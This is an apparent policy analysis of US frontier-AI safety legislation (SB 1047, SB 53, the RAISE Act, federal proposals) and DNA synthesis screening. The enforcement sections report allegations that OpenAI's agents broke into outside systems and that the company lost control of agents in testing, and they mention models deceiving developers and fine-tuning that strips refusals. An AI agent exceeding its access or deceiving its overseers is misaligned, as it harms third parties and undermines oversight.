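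Congress would do better to wait two years than to legislate now if the expected harm from being stuck with a bad rule exceeds the expected harm that a good rule would prevent in that time. A bad rule is a real possibility because many proposals identify risky models by the computing power used to train them, which Perault derides as regulating math. Such a threshold could miss a small design tool trained on virus genomes and catch a large model with little capability in biology. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection to size thresholds in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill.

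But delaying regulation may also have irreversible effects. Congress can amend a bad statute, though with difficulty, but it cannot undo a pandemic. If a rule cut the yearly chance of an attack that killed a million people by 0.1 percentage points, each year of delay would lead to a thousand more deaths on average. Nobody knows the true reduction, and it could be far smaller. The example shows only that option value can favor acting early as well as waiting.

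Legislators can also avoid some guesswork by writing a general duty and leaving the technical details to an agency. The duty of care in the September 2026 Senate talks took this approach. It would have been less likely to go out of date than a list of required tests, but companies would have had more trouble knowing in advance what it required. ICLE's argument remains strong against detailed technical requirements written into a statute.

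### Compliance costs and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain so much influence over a regulator that its rules serve them instead of the public. The version of this concern raised on behalf of startups, or "Little Tech," starts with the fixed costs of compliance. Perault argues that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while a startup has to take people away from work on its product. On a Lawfare podcast, he gave the example of impact assessments, in which a developer must predict how people might misuse its product long after release.

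The other premise is that the largest companies will have the most say in what the rules require. Perault and a colleague, Collin McCune, explain how this could happen in a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*. Suppose a federal agency publishes a safety test that every frontier model must pass before release. A few big companies advise the agency, and over time the test comes to suit their models, which makes it harder for new competitors to pass. They conclude that requiring a passing score amounts to requiring a license.

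Opponents argue that even milder proposals could favor established companies. If the ten largest laboratories wrote the standards and a regulator approved them, those laboratories could set rules that no newcomer could meet. Perault also objects to some voluntary certification, because if certified companies received protection from lawsuits, a startup that could not afford certification would be at a serious disadvantage.

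An exemption for smaller developers would address much of the complaint about cost. The September Senate draft would have applied only to the most capable models, which few startups can afford to train, and Andreessen Horowitz would exempt less powerful models from the disclosures it supports. The concern about influence is harder to address, but it also applies to self-regulation. The White House accord of September 2026, which the largest companies signed, makes each of them responsible for its own safety. A startup could at least challenge an agency that must publish its reasons and defend them in court more easily than it could challenge a company that regulates itself.

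Congress could also avoid depending on a single tester. The Belfer Center proposes that the government license private auditors to enforce biological safeguards in frontier models. Several auditors would be harder for one company to capture, although they might compete for business by being lenient. Perault would prefer to have many affordable benchmarks and have the government report on their quality.

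In biology, the cost objection is strongest for university groups that make design tools and have no compliance staff, a case the AI industry rarely raises. Exempting small developers would leave out many of these tools, but covering them could impose paperwork on laboratories that have never built anything dangerous. Legislators would have to select tools by what they can do, which is harder than selecting companies by size.

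### Open-weight models

Defenders of open-weight models have a separate objection. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious accounts, and add safeguards after a failure. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these controls. A user can run the model without the filter and train it further on new examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot see this happening or recall the copies.

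A legal duty is fair only if the party bound by it can carry it out, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor users, report most incidents or shut the model down. Defenders conclude that a law requiring these things would in practice ban the release of capable open models. Researchers would then lose models they can inspect, adapt and run on confidential data. Startups would lose models they can build products on, which partly explains why the objection matters to Andreessen Horowitz.

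The best reply is that the developer still controls the model until it publishes it. The developer can leave dangerous virology out of the training data, and it can hire experts to remove the safeguards and test what the model will do, since an attacker would also try to remove them. The case for such testing is stronger than it is for a model the company can withdraw, because publication is permanent.

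This reply supports a duty to test but not a duty to guarantee safety, because someone may later train the model on biological data that the developer never had. A failed test would also burden an open-weight developer more than a company that hosts its model. The company can add a filter and release the model anyway, while the open-weight developer may have to retrain the model or withhold it. No American statute can recall a model that a foreign developer has already published.

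### What the opponents would accept

Opponents of new rules range from those who want none to those who want Congress to write a narrow statute. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and Johnson trusts the companies to police themselves. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", which Winter and Bullock describe as the government enforcing existing law and helping industry regulate itself. The think tank TechFreedom wants a regulatory sandbox, which gives developers leeway to experiment while consumer protection law stays in force (*On AI Regulation, FCC, FTC Must Stay Within Statutory Authority*).

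Andreessen Horowitz would accept a little more. Its roadmap supports a national rule requiring developers to disclose who built a model, when they released it, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, its languages and its terms of service. No one could determine from these facts whether the model can help make a pathogen. The firm opposes laws like California's that make developers publish safety plans, arguing that companies with the most lawyers can comply most easily. But McCune regards a permanent legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, as fairly uncontroversial. The current version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, from Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, would provide that basis and have the center help agencies develop voluntary best practices (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient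 for AI Preemption*).

Cruz's 2025 framework already included a pillar on stopping "nefarious uses" of AI, according to R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*. A year later he had moved further and was negotiating a duty of care that would apply to how companies design their models, a departure from the principle of regulating only use.

Londoño went from criticizing government vetting to asking for a law. The June restrictions followed an executive order that had described testing as voluntary. Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get them lifted, and the government never published a standard that the models had failed. Londoño still thinks approval like the Food and Drug Administration's is a poor fit for AI and likely to invite regulatory capture and political favoritism, but considers the informal system worse in some ways because companies have no clear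 way to appeal. Londoño therefore wants Congress to create a process limited to significant risks, with clear criteria and checks on the regulator. In October, Londoño added the condition that a federal framework must override state laws (*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, 2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors stronger rules, interprets the June episode in much the same way. Its paper *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

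## The case for binding duties on AI developers

Londoño came to support a law because the government's informal control over AI models had no clear limits. Most advocates of binding duties argue instead from the companies' incentives. A developer that releases a model early collects the revenue and saves the cost of further testing. If someone then uses the model to make a pathogen, nearly all the victims will be outside the company, and most will never have been its customers. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will spend too little on preventing that harm.

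Suppose that another month of testing would cost a developer $50 million and reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. On average, the testing would be worth $100 million to society, twice what it cost. But if the company would bear only a hundredth of the damage, the testing would be worth just $1 million to it, and its managers would have a financial reason to skip it. Some managers clearly care about more than money, but without a legal duty, the public has to rely on them to put safety ahead of profit.

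Competition puts pressure even on developers that want to be careful. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy once committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. In February 2026, the company announced a new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that dropped this unconditional promise. Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem" in which the overall risk depends on several developers, so one that paused alone might achieve little. A statute would ease that problem among the companies it covered, because none of them could win customers from the others by skipping a required precaution.

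Officials also cannot respond to a danger that a company does not disclose. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The allegations concern software rather than pathogens, but a worrying result in a biological test would be even easier to keep secret, since there would be no hacked company to report it.

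Hawley and Blumenthal relied on the same reasoning when they told congressional leaders that industry-led evaluations were "not enough". So did state senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The act's opening findings acknowledge that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but state that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information.

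### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

Two of the companies that a federal law would bind have asked for one. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, proposes a law for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, and publish a risk report at least every six months.

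Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator and give it access to the developer's most capable models and the unredacted report. The evaluator would state in a published review whether it agreed with the company's assessment. Since companies might choose lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

The framework is less definite about whether the government should be able to block a model, the question that divided the Senate negotiators. Anthropic thinks there should be some way to block or deter dangerous releases and offers several options. An agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court and let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant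 catastrophic risk.

That may explain why Anthropic reportedly objected to the injunction power in the September Senate draft. The objection is consistent with Anthropic's own proposal if the draft would have let the department act on its own view of a model's risk, but it is harder to reconcile if the draft already had limits like those Anthropic proposed.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the company supported state transparency laws but that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient". It warns that releasing AI systems without safeguards could make biological weapons substantially easier to develop.

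OpenAI moved toward binding rules more gradually. In June 2026 it proposed that the federal government evaluate the most capable models before release but not decide whether companies could deploy them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). By September, after OpenAI's own agents had broken into outside systems, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, he also called for governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop.

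Lehane would apply the requirements only to the few well-funded frontier laboratories, and he opposes using them to restrict open-weight models. Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports state legislation, including a California bill on DNA synthesis screening.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the most important obligations in OpenAI's more detailed blueprint depend on earlier steps that the blueprint does not state. A duty to undergo an audit, for example, achieves little until someone has decided what the auditor should check and who is qualified to do it. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem in its own proposal, because a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

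The companies' support weakens the claim that frontier developers could not operate under binding duties. It does not prove that their proposals are good policy. A single national law could spare the companies from complying with many state laws, and they have an interest in shaping rules that their competitors must also follow.

### SB 1047 and its veto

California came closest to imposing a real safety standard. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024), would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon.

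Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model, or used it internally except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

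Most of the largest AI companies opposed the bill, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. So did Andreessen Horowitz, Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle frontier safety. Supporters of open-weight models objected that developers would be responsible for altered copies they no longer controlled. This objection had some merit, because the duty of care covered many modified versions of a model. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

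Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would hold large systems to strict standards even for basic functions, regardless of whether they handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.

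Newsom rejected two common arguments against state regulation. He said California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He wanted any such approach to be based on evidence of what AI systems could do.

Wiener responded that companies building a powerful technology now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted the governor's stated reason for the veto, that the bill covered too few models. The remedy for that was to cover more models, but Mowshowitz thought a broader bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed.

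Newsom's worry about small models is serious for biological design tools. But he later signed a law that used the same computing threshold and fully regulated an even narrower group of companies, so the threshold was probably not the decisive problem. He may have been willing to accept a crude threshold for a disclosure rule but not for a duty of care.

### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

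After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier AI policy. Their report emphasized transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests this emphasis may have encouraged Wiener to turn SB 53 into a new AI safety bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

To get SB 53 passed, Wiener gave up the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the shutdown requirement. He also dropped annual audits, a proposed state board and checks on customers who rented enough computing power to train a large model. The law still required developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, and it protected employees who raised concerns. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, according to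 a California Legislature analysis. Under the final law, a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest provisions in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to test whether a model created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm before deploying it, and prohibited deployment if it did, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

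The amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced most of the original text with language close to California's. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for later ones (previously $30 million), according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) |
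|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train, or of costly modified versions | Developers of general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities |
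| How biological weapons count as harm | Creation or use of one that results in mass casualties | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care; test before release; withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk; undergo yearly audits; report incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; report incidents within 15 days | Same publication duties, in more detail; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement and pay toward the cost of oversight |
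| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat; also damages and court orders | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Start date | None; audits and the largest penalties would have begun on 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The two enacted laws have a gap in enforcement against smaller developers. A developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million a year must publish basic facts about its model and report incidents. However, the main civil penalties in both laws apply only to larger developers.

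New York added a rulemaking office to California's model. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* emphasizes this office, which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services and funded by fees on developers. The office could require more reporting without new legislation. But the final act lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

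Illinois has since gone further than both states by requiring independent audits (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). OpenAI supports those audits but does not want states to run highly technical reviews or manage major national security risks. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons would arguably involve both.

### A model that gives biological uplift

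A hypothetical company with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $400 million on computing to train a chatbot, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Before release, the company runs a trial in which beginners attempt laboratory tasks relevant to making a dangerous virus. Those using the chatbot succeed far more often than those using textbooks and search engines.

Under SB 1047, the company would have had to decide whether the model could materially enable a mass-casualty attack, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It would also have had to take reasonable care to add safeguards. For example, it might have filtered dangerous questions and tested whether users could get around the filter. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not have released the model.

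The bill did not precisely define "unreasonable." To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared the developer's precautions with those of similar developers and considered how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk. If the developer had released the model anyway and created an imminent threat to public safety, a first violation could have cost it up to $40 million and a later one up to $120 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order the developer to stop.

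Under SB 53, whether a company can release a model depends on what it has already promised. Suppose the company says in its published framework that it will not release a model with a certain level of biological capability until two outside teams have tried and failed to bypass the safeguards. Releasing the model without those tests would violate the law and could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company has promised only an internal review, it can release the model after that review.

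Either way, the company must publish a summary of the biological assessment and its results by the time of release. It may remove details that would endanger public safety, which is sensible when they might help an attacker. But SB 53 only requires the company to keep the unredacted information for five years, so officials might need a subpoena to see it. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted safety protocol and audit report on request.

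The company also does not have to report the trial as a "critical safety incident", because an incident generally requires actual harm, not just the discovery of a dangerous ability. A model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk can also qualify. If the company assesses the danger from using the model internally, it must send the state a summary, normally every three months.

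The RAISE Act will require much the same of the company in New York from January 2027. The company will have to describe its precautions in more detail and report incidents sooner, but it may still release the model. Under Anthropic's proposal, an independent evaluator would also review the company's conclusions, and a finding of significant catastrophic risk could lead an agency to seek a ban.

Both state laws cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a specialized tool trained on virus genomes would be exempt however much computing power its training used. SB 1047 had no such condition, although few biological tools would have reached its $100 million threshold.

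SB 53 improves on SB 1047 in how it treats information that people can readily find elsewhere. Both exclude such information, but SB 53 counts only sources other than general-purpose AI models. A company therefore cannot excuse what its chatbot reveals by showing that a competitor's chatbot reveals it too, and the exclusion does not expand with each new model.

### Disclosure without a safety standard

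Critics of transparency laws object that a company can comply with them and still release a dangerous model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 sets a low bar, requiring a developer to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Defenders can reply that a published plan becomes binding in an important sense. OpenAI wrote its own *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the catastrophic risks in SB 53 and the "systemic" risks in EU law, but California can penalize the company for failing to follow it. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects safety employees who report violations. Legislators can use the disclosures to compare companies' practices before they write a stricter standard.

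This reply defends disclosure convincingly, but it does not fill the gap that critics describe. A developer under commercial pressure can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's change to its voluntary policy shows that such pressure can affect even a company that supports regulation. Penalizing broken promises may also encourage companies to make vague ones. Fully covered developers earn more than $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of their annual revenue.

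A transparency law works best when bad publicity would hurt a company, or when legislators are ready to act on what they learn. It offers less protection against a developer that discloses a serious biological risk and releases the model anyway.

### Lawsuits as an alternative

Instead of writing safety rules, legislators could make developers pay for the harm their models help cause. Developers would then choose their own precautions, which is attractive when they know more about their models than any regulator does. California's civil code, which the state's Senate Judiciary Committee cited in its analysis of SB 1047, already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

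Winning a lawsuit against an AI developer after a biological attack would be difficult. A victim would have to show that the developer was careless and that this helped cause the injury. The developer could argue that the attacker's deliberate crime caused the injury, or that a textbook would have helped the attacker just as much. The best evidence might be in the developer's chat logs, but investigators would have to identify the attacker's account to find it.

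Even victims who won in court might collect little. If an attack killed a million people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the damages would come to $10 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay only a tenth of that. Its owners would have little financial reason to prevent the rest of the harm, because they could not lose more than the company was worth. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

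Liability therefore works better for smaller harms than for a pandemic, where a duty that applies before release has a clear advantage. Liability can still support such a duty, and SB 1047 would have combined the two by letting the attorney general seek damages as well as penalties. The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its users.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave existing negligence law in place. The RAISE Act creates no new private right to sue, and it lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Still, a developer's published safety framework could help a plaintiff, since a jury may find the developer careless if it ignored its own framework. Anthropic's federal proposal would also preserve lawsuits under state law, and following the federal rules would not by itself protect a developer from liability.

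### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, when it claimed that OpenAI had violated the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law.

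Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is a much larger test, but it relies on broader laws. Bonta alleges violations of California's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

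Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta can seek $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. He would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach $1 million, the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The older laws may be more useful for getting the court orders he also wants, which would make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them.

They also avoid a limit in SB 53. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in apparently caused neither. OpenAI might have had to report the break-in if its agents had deceived the company in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk, but such deception would be harder to establish than the break-in.

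A coalition of 15 states also wants OpenAI to account for the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. None of these cases concerns biological misuse, so no court has yet had to decide how much biological risk a developer may accept. From 1 January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the incidents developers report under SB 53. New York's first such report is due a year later.

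## The case for regulating DNA orders

Someone with a dangerous design still has to obtain the DNA, so many biosecurity specialists would legally require the companies that sell it to screen orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis, the step that turns a digital sequence into physical material, as the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse. Screening works the same way wherever the buyer found the design, even if it came from an open-weight model that a foreign developer has already published. It also places no requirements on AI companies, so it avoids most of the objections that Cruz and Andreessen Horowitz raise against regulating models.

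Software checks the sequence a customer orders, and a trained biologist reviews the orders it flags. Many large suppliers voluntarily screen both orders and customers, but experts estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened, according to *Competitive Compliance*, a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation and the American Enterprise Institute (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026). No government body checks how well suppliers screen the rest.

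In recent tests, several US companies shipped fragments of select agent viruses to home addresses without asking about the buyer, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026). The same summary quotes Emily Leproust, chief executive of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, as saying that most suppliers behave well but "there are some companies that are not good actors".

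### Who supports a mandate

On 3 June 2026, AI executives, biologists and former White House officials published an open letter asking for a law that would require screening and record-keeping. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organize the letter. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, security experts from both parties and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Three weeks later, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, quoted to the White House science office the letter's warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from biological weapons would "meaningfully erode" (Ossoff 2026).

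The AI executives' signatures are weaker evidence than they look, because a law on DNA sellers would cost their companies almost nothing and might ease the pressure for rules on models. The DNA makers would have to comply with the law, so their support is better evidence that it is workable. Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed a Senate bill to require screening, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, argued for regulation in an opinion article, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

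### Voluntary screening from 2002 to 2023

In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic material and a published sequence, without starting from live virus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, described the work as a warning that terrorists could do the same. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how suppliers responded before the government did. After the 2001 anthrax letters, Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first suppliers to screen orders, agreed to test software that compared them with the genomes of select agents.

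In June 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and had a short fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. Seven DNA suppliers formed a consortium that summer to prevent misuse. They also wanted a say in any regulation, partly because a loosely worded 2004 statute on smallpox had alarmed them.

That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory panel, recommended that the government develop and mandate common screening standards. It also recommended that federal research money go only to scientists who bought from compliant suppliers. But the panel acknowledged that scientists disagreed about which sequences should count as dangerous. A federal working group took up the question in 2007 and preferred voluntary guidance, which agencies could update more easily than a statute and no regulator would have to enforce.

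While the government deliberated, suppliers argued over how much screening was enough. In 2009, two large manufacturers proposed a fully automated check, faster and cheaper than having experts review doubtful orders. Critics said it was less effective than the screening many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. Several leading suppliers then founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to a common protocol that included expert review.

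The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its voluntary guidance in October 2010. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, welcomed it and argued against anything stricter. A National Academies study had just found that scientists could not predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease, so a detailed federal list of dangerous sequences might have taken a long time to build and soon gone out of date. In 2015, the J. Craig Venter Institute reported that suppliers widely followed the guidance. It added that a condition on federal research funding would give suppliers a strong incentive to comply, because federally funded scientists bought so much of the DNA.

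In 2018, Canadian scientists published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox whose genome many had thought too large and awkward to build. Federal officials began reviewing the guidance that year, let the review lapse, restarted it in 2020 and finished it in October 2023.

As that review was ending in July 2023, Representative Anna Eshoo of California and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, both Democrats, introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, the first bill to call for mandatory screening standards. Hickenlooper and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act the same week. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended.

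### The 2024 framework and Order 14292

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI made screening a condition of federal funding, 17 years after the advisory panel had suggested it. Under the framework that followed in 2024, federally funded scientists would have to buy from suppliers that stated, publicly or on request, that they screened orders. The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025.

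The framework relied on suppliers' own statements because there was no way to check them. President Biden's executive order had required NIST to write technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to design stress tests. Neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation also put the framework's status in doubt.

Order 14292, which halted Biden's policy on risky pathogen research, came nine days after the framework's start date. It called for a new framework for DNA orders with stronger enforcement, and for a legislative proposal to cover the market beyond federal grantees. The new framework was due in early August 2025. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit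 that also works on biological threats.

| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Double-stranded DNA | DNA and RNA | DNA and RNA | DNA and RNA |
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides, from 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop machines | Not covered | Advice to makers and users | Conditions on sale | Conditions on sale and on each job |
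| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Condition of federal funding | Condition of federal funding |
| Who checks the screening | Nobody | Nobody | The supplier vouches for itself | NIST |
| How long suppliers keep records | 8 years | 3 years, or 8 if possible | 3 years | 8 years |

### How the November 2026 policy works

Once the rules apply, a university biologist with a federal grant must buy genes from an "Adherent Supplier" on a public list that HHS will maintain with the Department of Agriculture. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the supplier must verify the customer's identity and submit each order to a screener that NIST has verified. Some suppliers may meet these duties jointly with another company.

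The screener compares the order with a list of sequences of concern, using a method that NIST maintains. If it finds a match, it notifies federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier must also report any concern it cannot resolve. It keeps its records for at least eight years, so investigators can search them if an unexplained pathogen appears later.

Screening starts at 50 nucleotides, the chemical units that make up DNA and RNA. A gene usually has hundreds or thousands. Any minimum length is a compromise, because a very short sequence is more likely to resemble something dangerous by chance, and each false alarm takes up an expert's time. The 2010 guidance set the minimum at 200 nucleotides. When HHS asked for comments in 2020, most commenters who addressed the minimum wanted to lower it to between 40 and 50.

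Benchtop machines need a different kind of rule, because a check on the buyer happens only once. Under the new policy, machines bought by federally funded laboratories must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorized. NIST can allow limited offline use.

NIST will also write the screening standards and test the system by posing as an adversary to see whether screeners and suppliers catch suspicious orders. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

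The penalties fall on buyers and resemble those in the July research policy: False Claims Act suits, loss of funding and up to five years without new federal money. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to centralize purchasing. The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, and they will take full effect in October 2027.

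### What the policy leaves out

A private company or individual that takes no federal life-sciences money can still buy DNA from any supplier. The policy's text says officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability" to all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism for doing so. Suppliers with both public and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. Those that sell only to private customers have little reason to start screening, which would make them more attractive to an attacker.

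Machines already in laboratories are another gap. Gronvall points out that the policy applies only to new equipment. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but does not require them to. A supplier's checks on its customers do not address machines sold years ago.

NIST must do a great deal in less than a year, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubts that the money is guaranteed. If NIST verified too few screeners by the deadline, the government would have to postpone the requirement or leave scientists with few places to buy DNA. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects university biosafety officers to have a heavy workload too. He welcomes the policy but criticizes its minimum sequence length and the vagueness of some key terms.

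A later president could weaken or withdraw all of this, as Trump did with Biden's order. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, which allows technical updates but may also encourage each administration to start over.

### S. 3741, H.R. 10197 and a voluntary alternative

A statute could cover private sales and would outlast a change of president. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, on 29 January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require the private sector to screen orders. The Senate referred it to Cruz's Commerce Committee.

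The bill covers anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA, as well as companies that sell the machines for making it. The commerce secretary would have to issue regulations within one year and update them at least every two years. Suppliers would screen every order against an official list and verify every customer. The bill also provides for ways to spot suspicious patterns across suppliers without exposing customers' designs. Auditors would test suppliers' systems. Penalties for violations could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. Anyone receiving federal funds could buy only from compliant suppliers.

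Unlike the penalties in the November policy, these fall on the supplier, so they would work even when neither the buyer nor the seller receives public money. Foreign companies would also have to screen if they wanted American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. This is a large incentive, since the US makes 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases by Mehta and Hopkins's estimate. They think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

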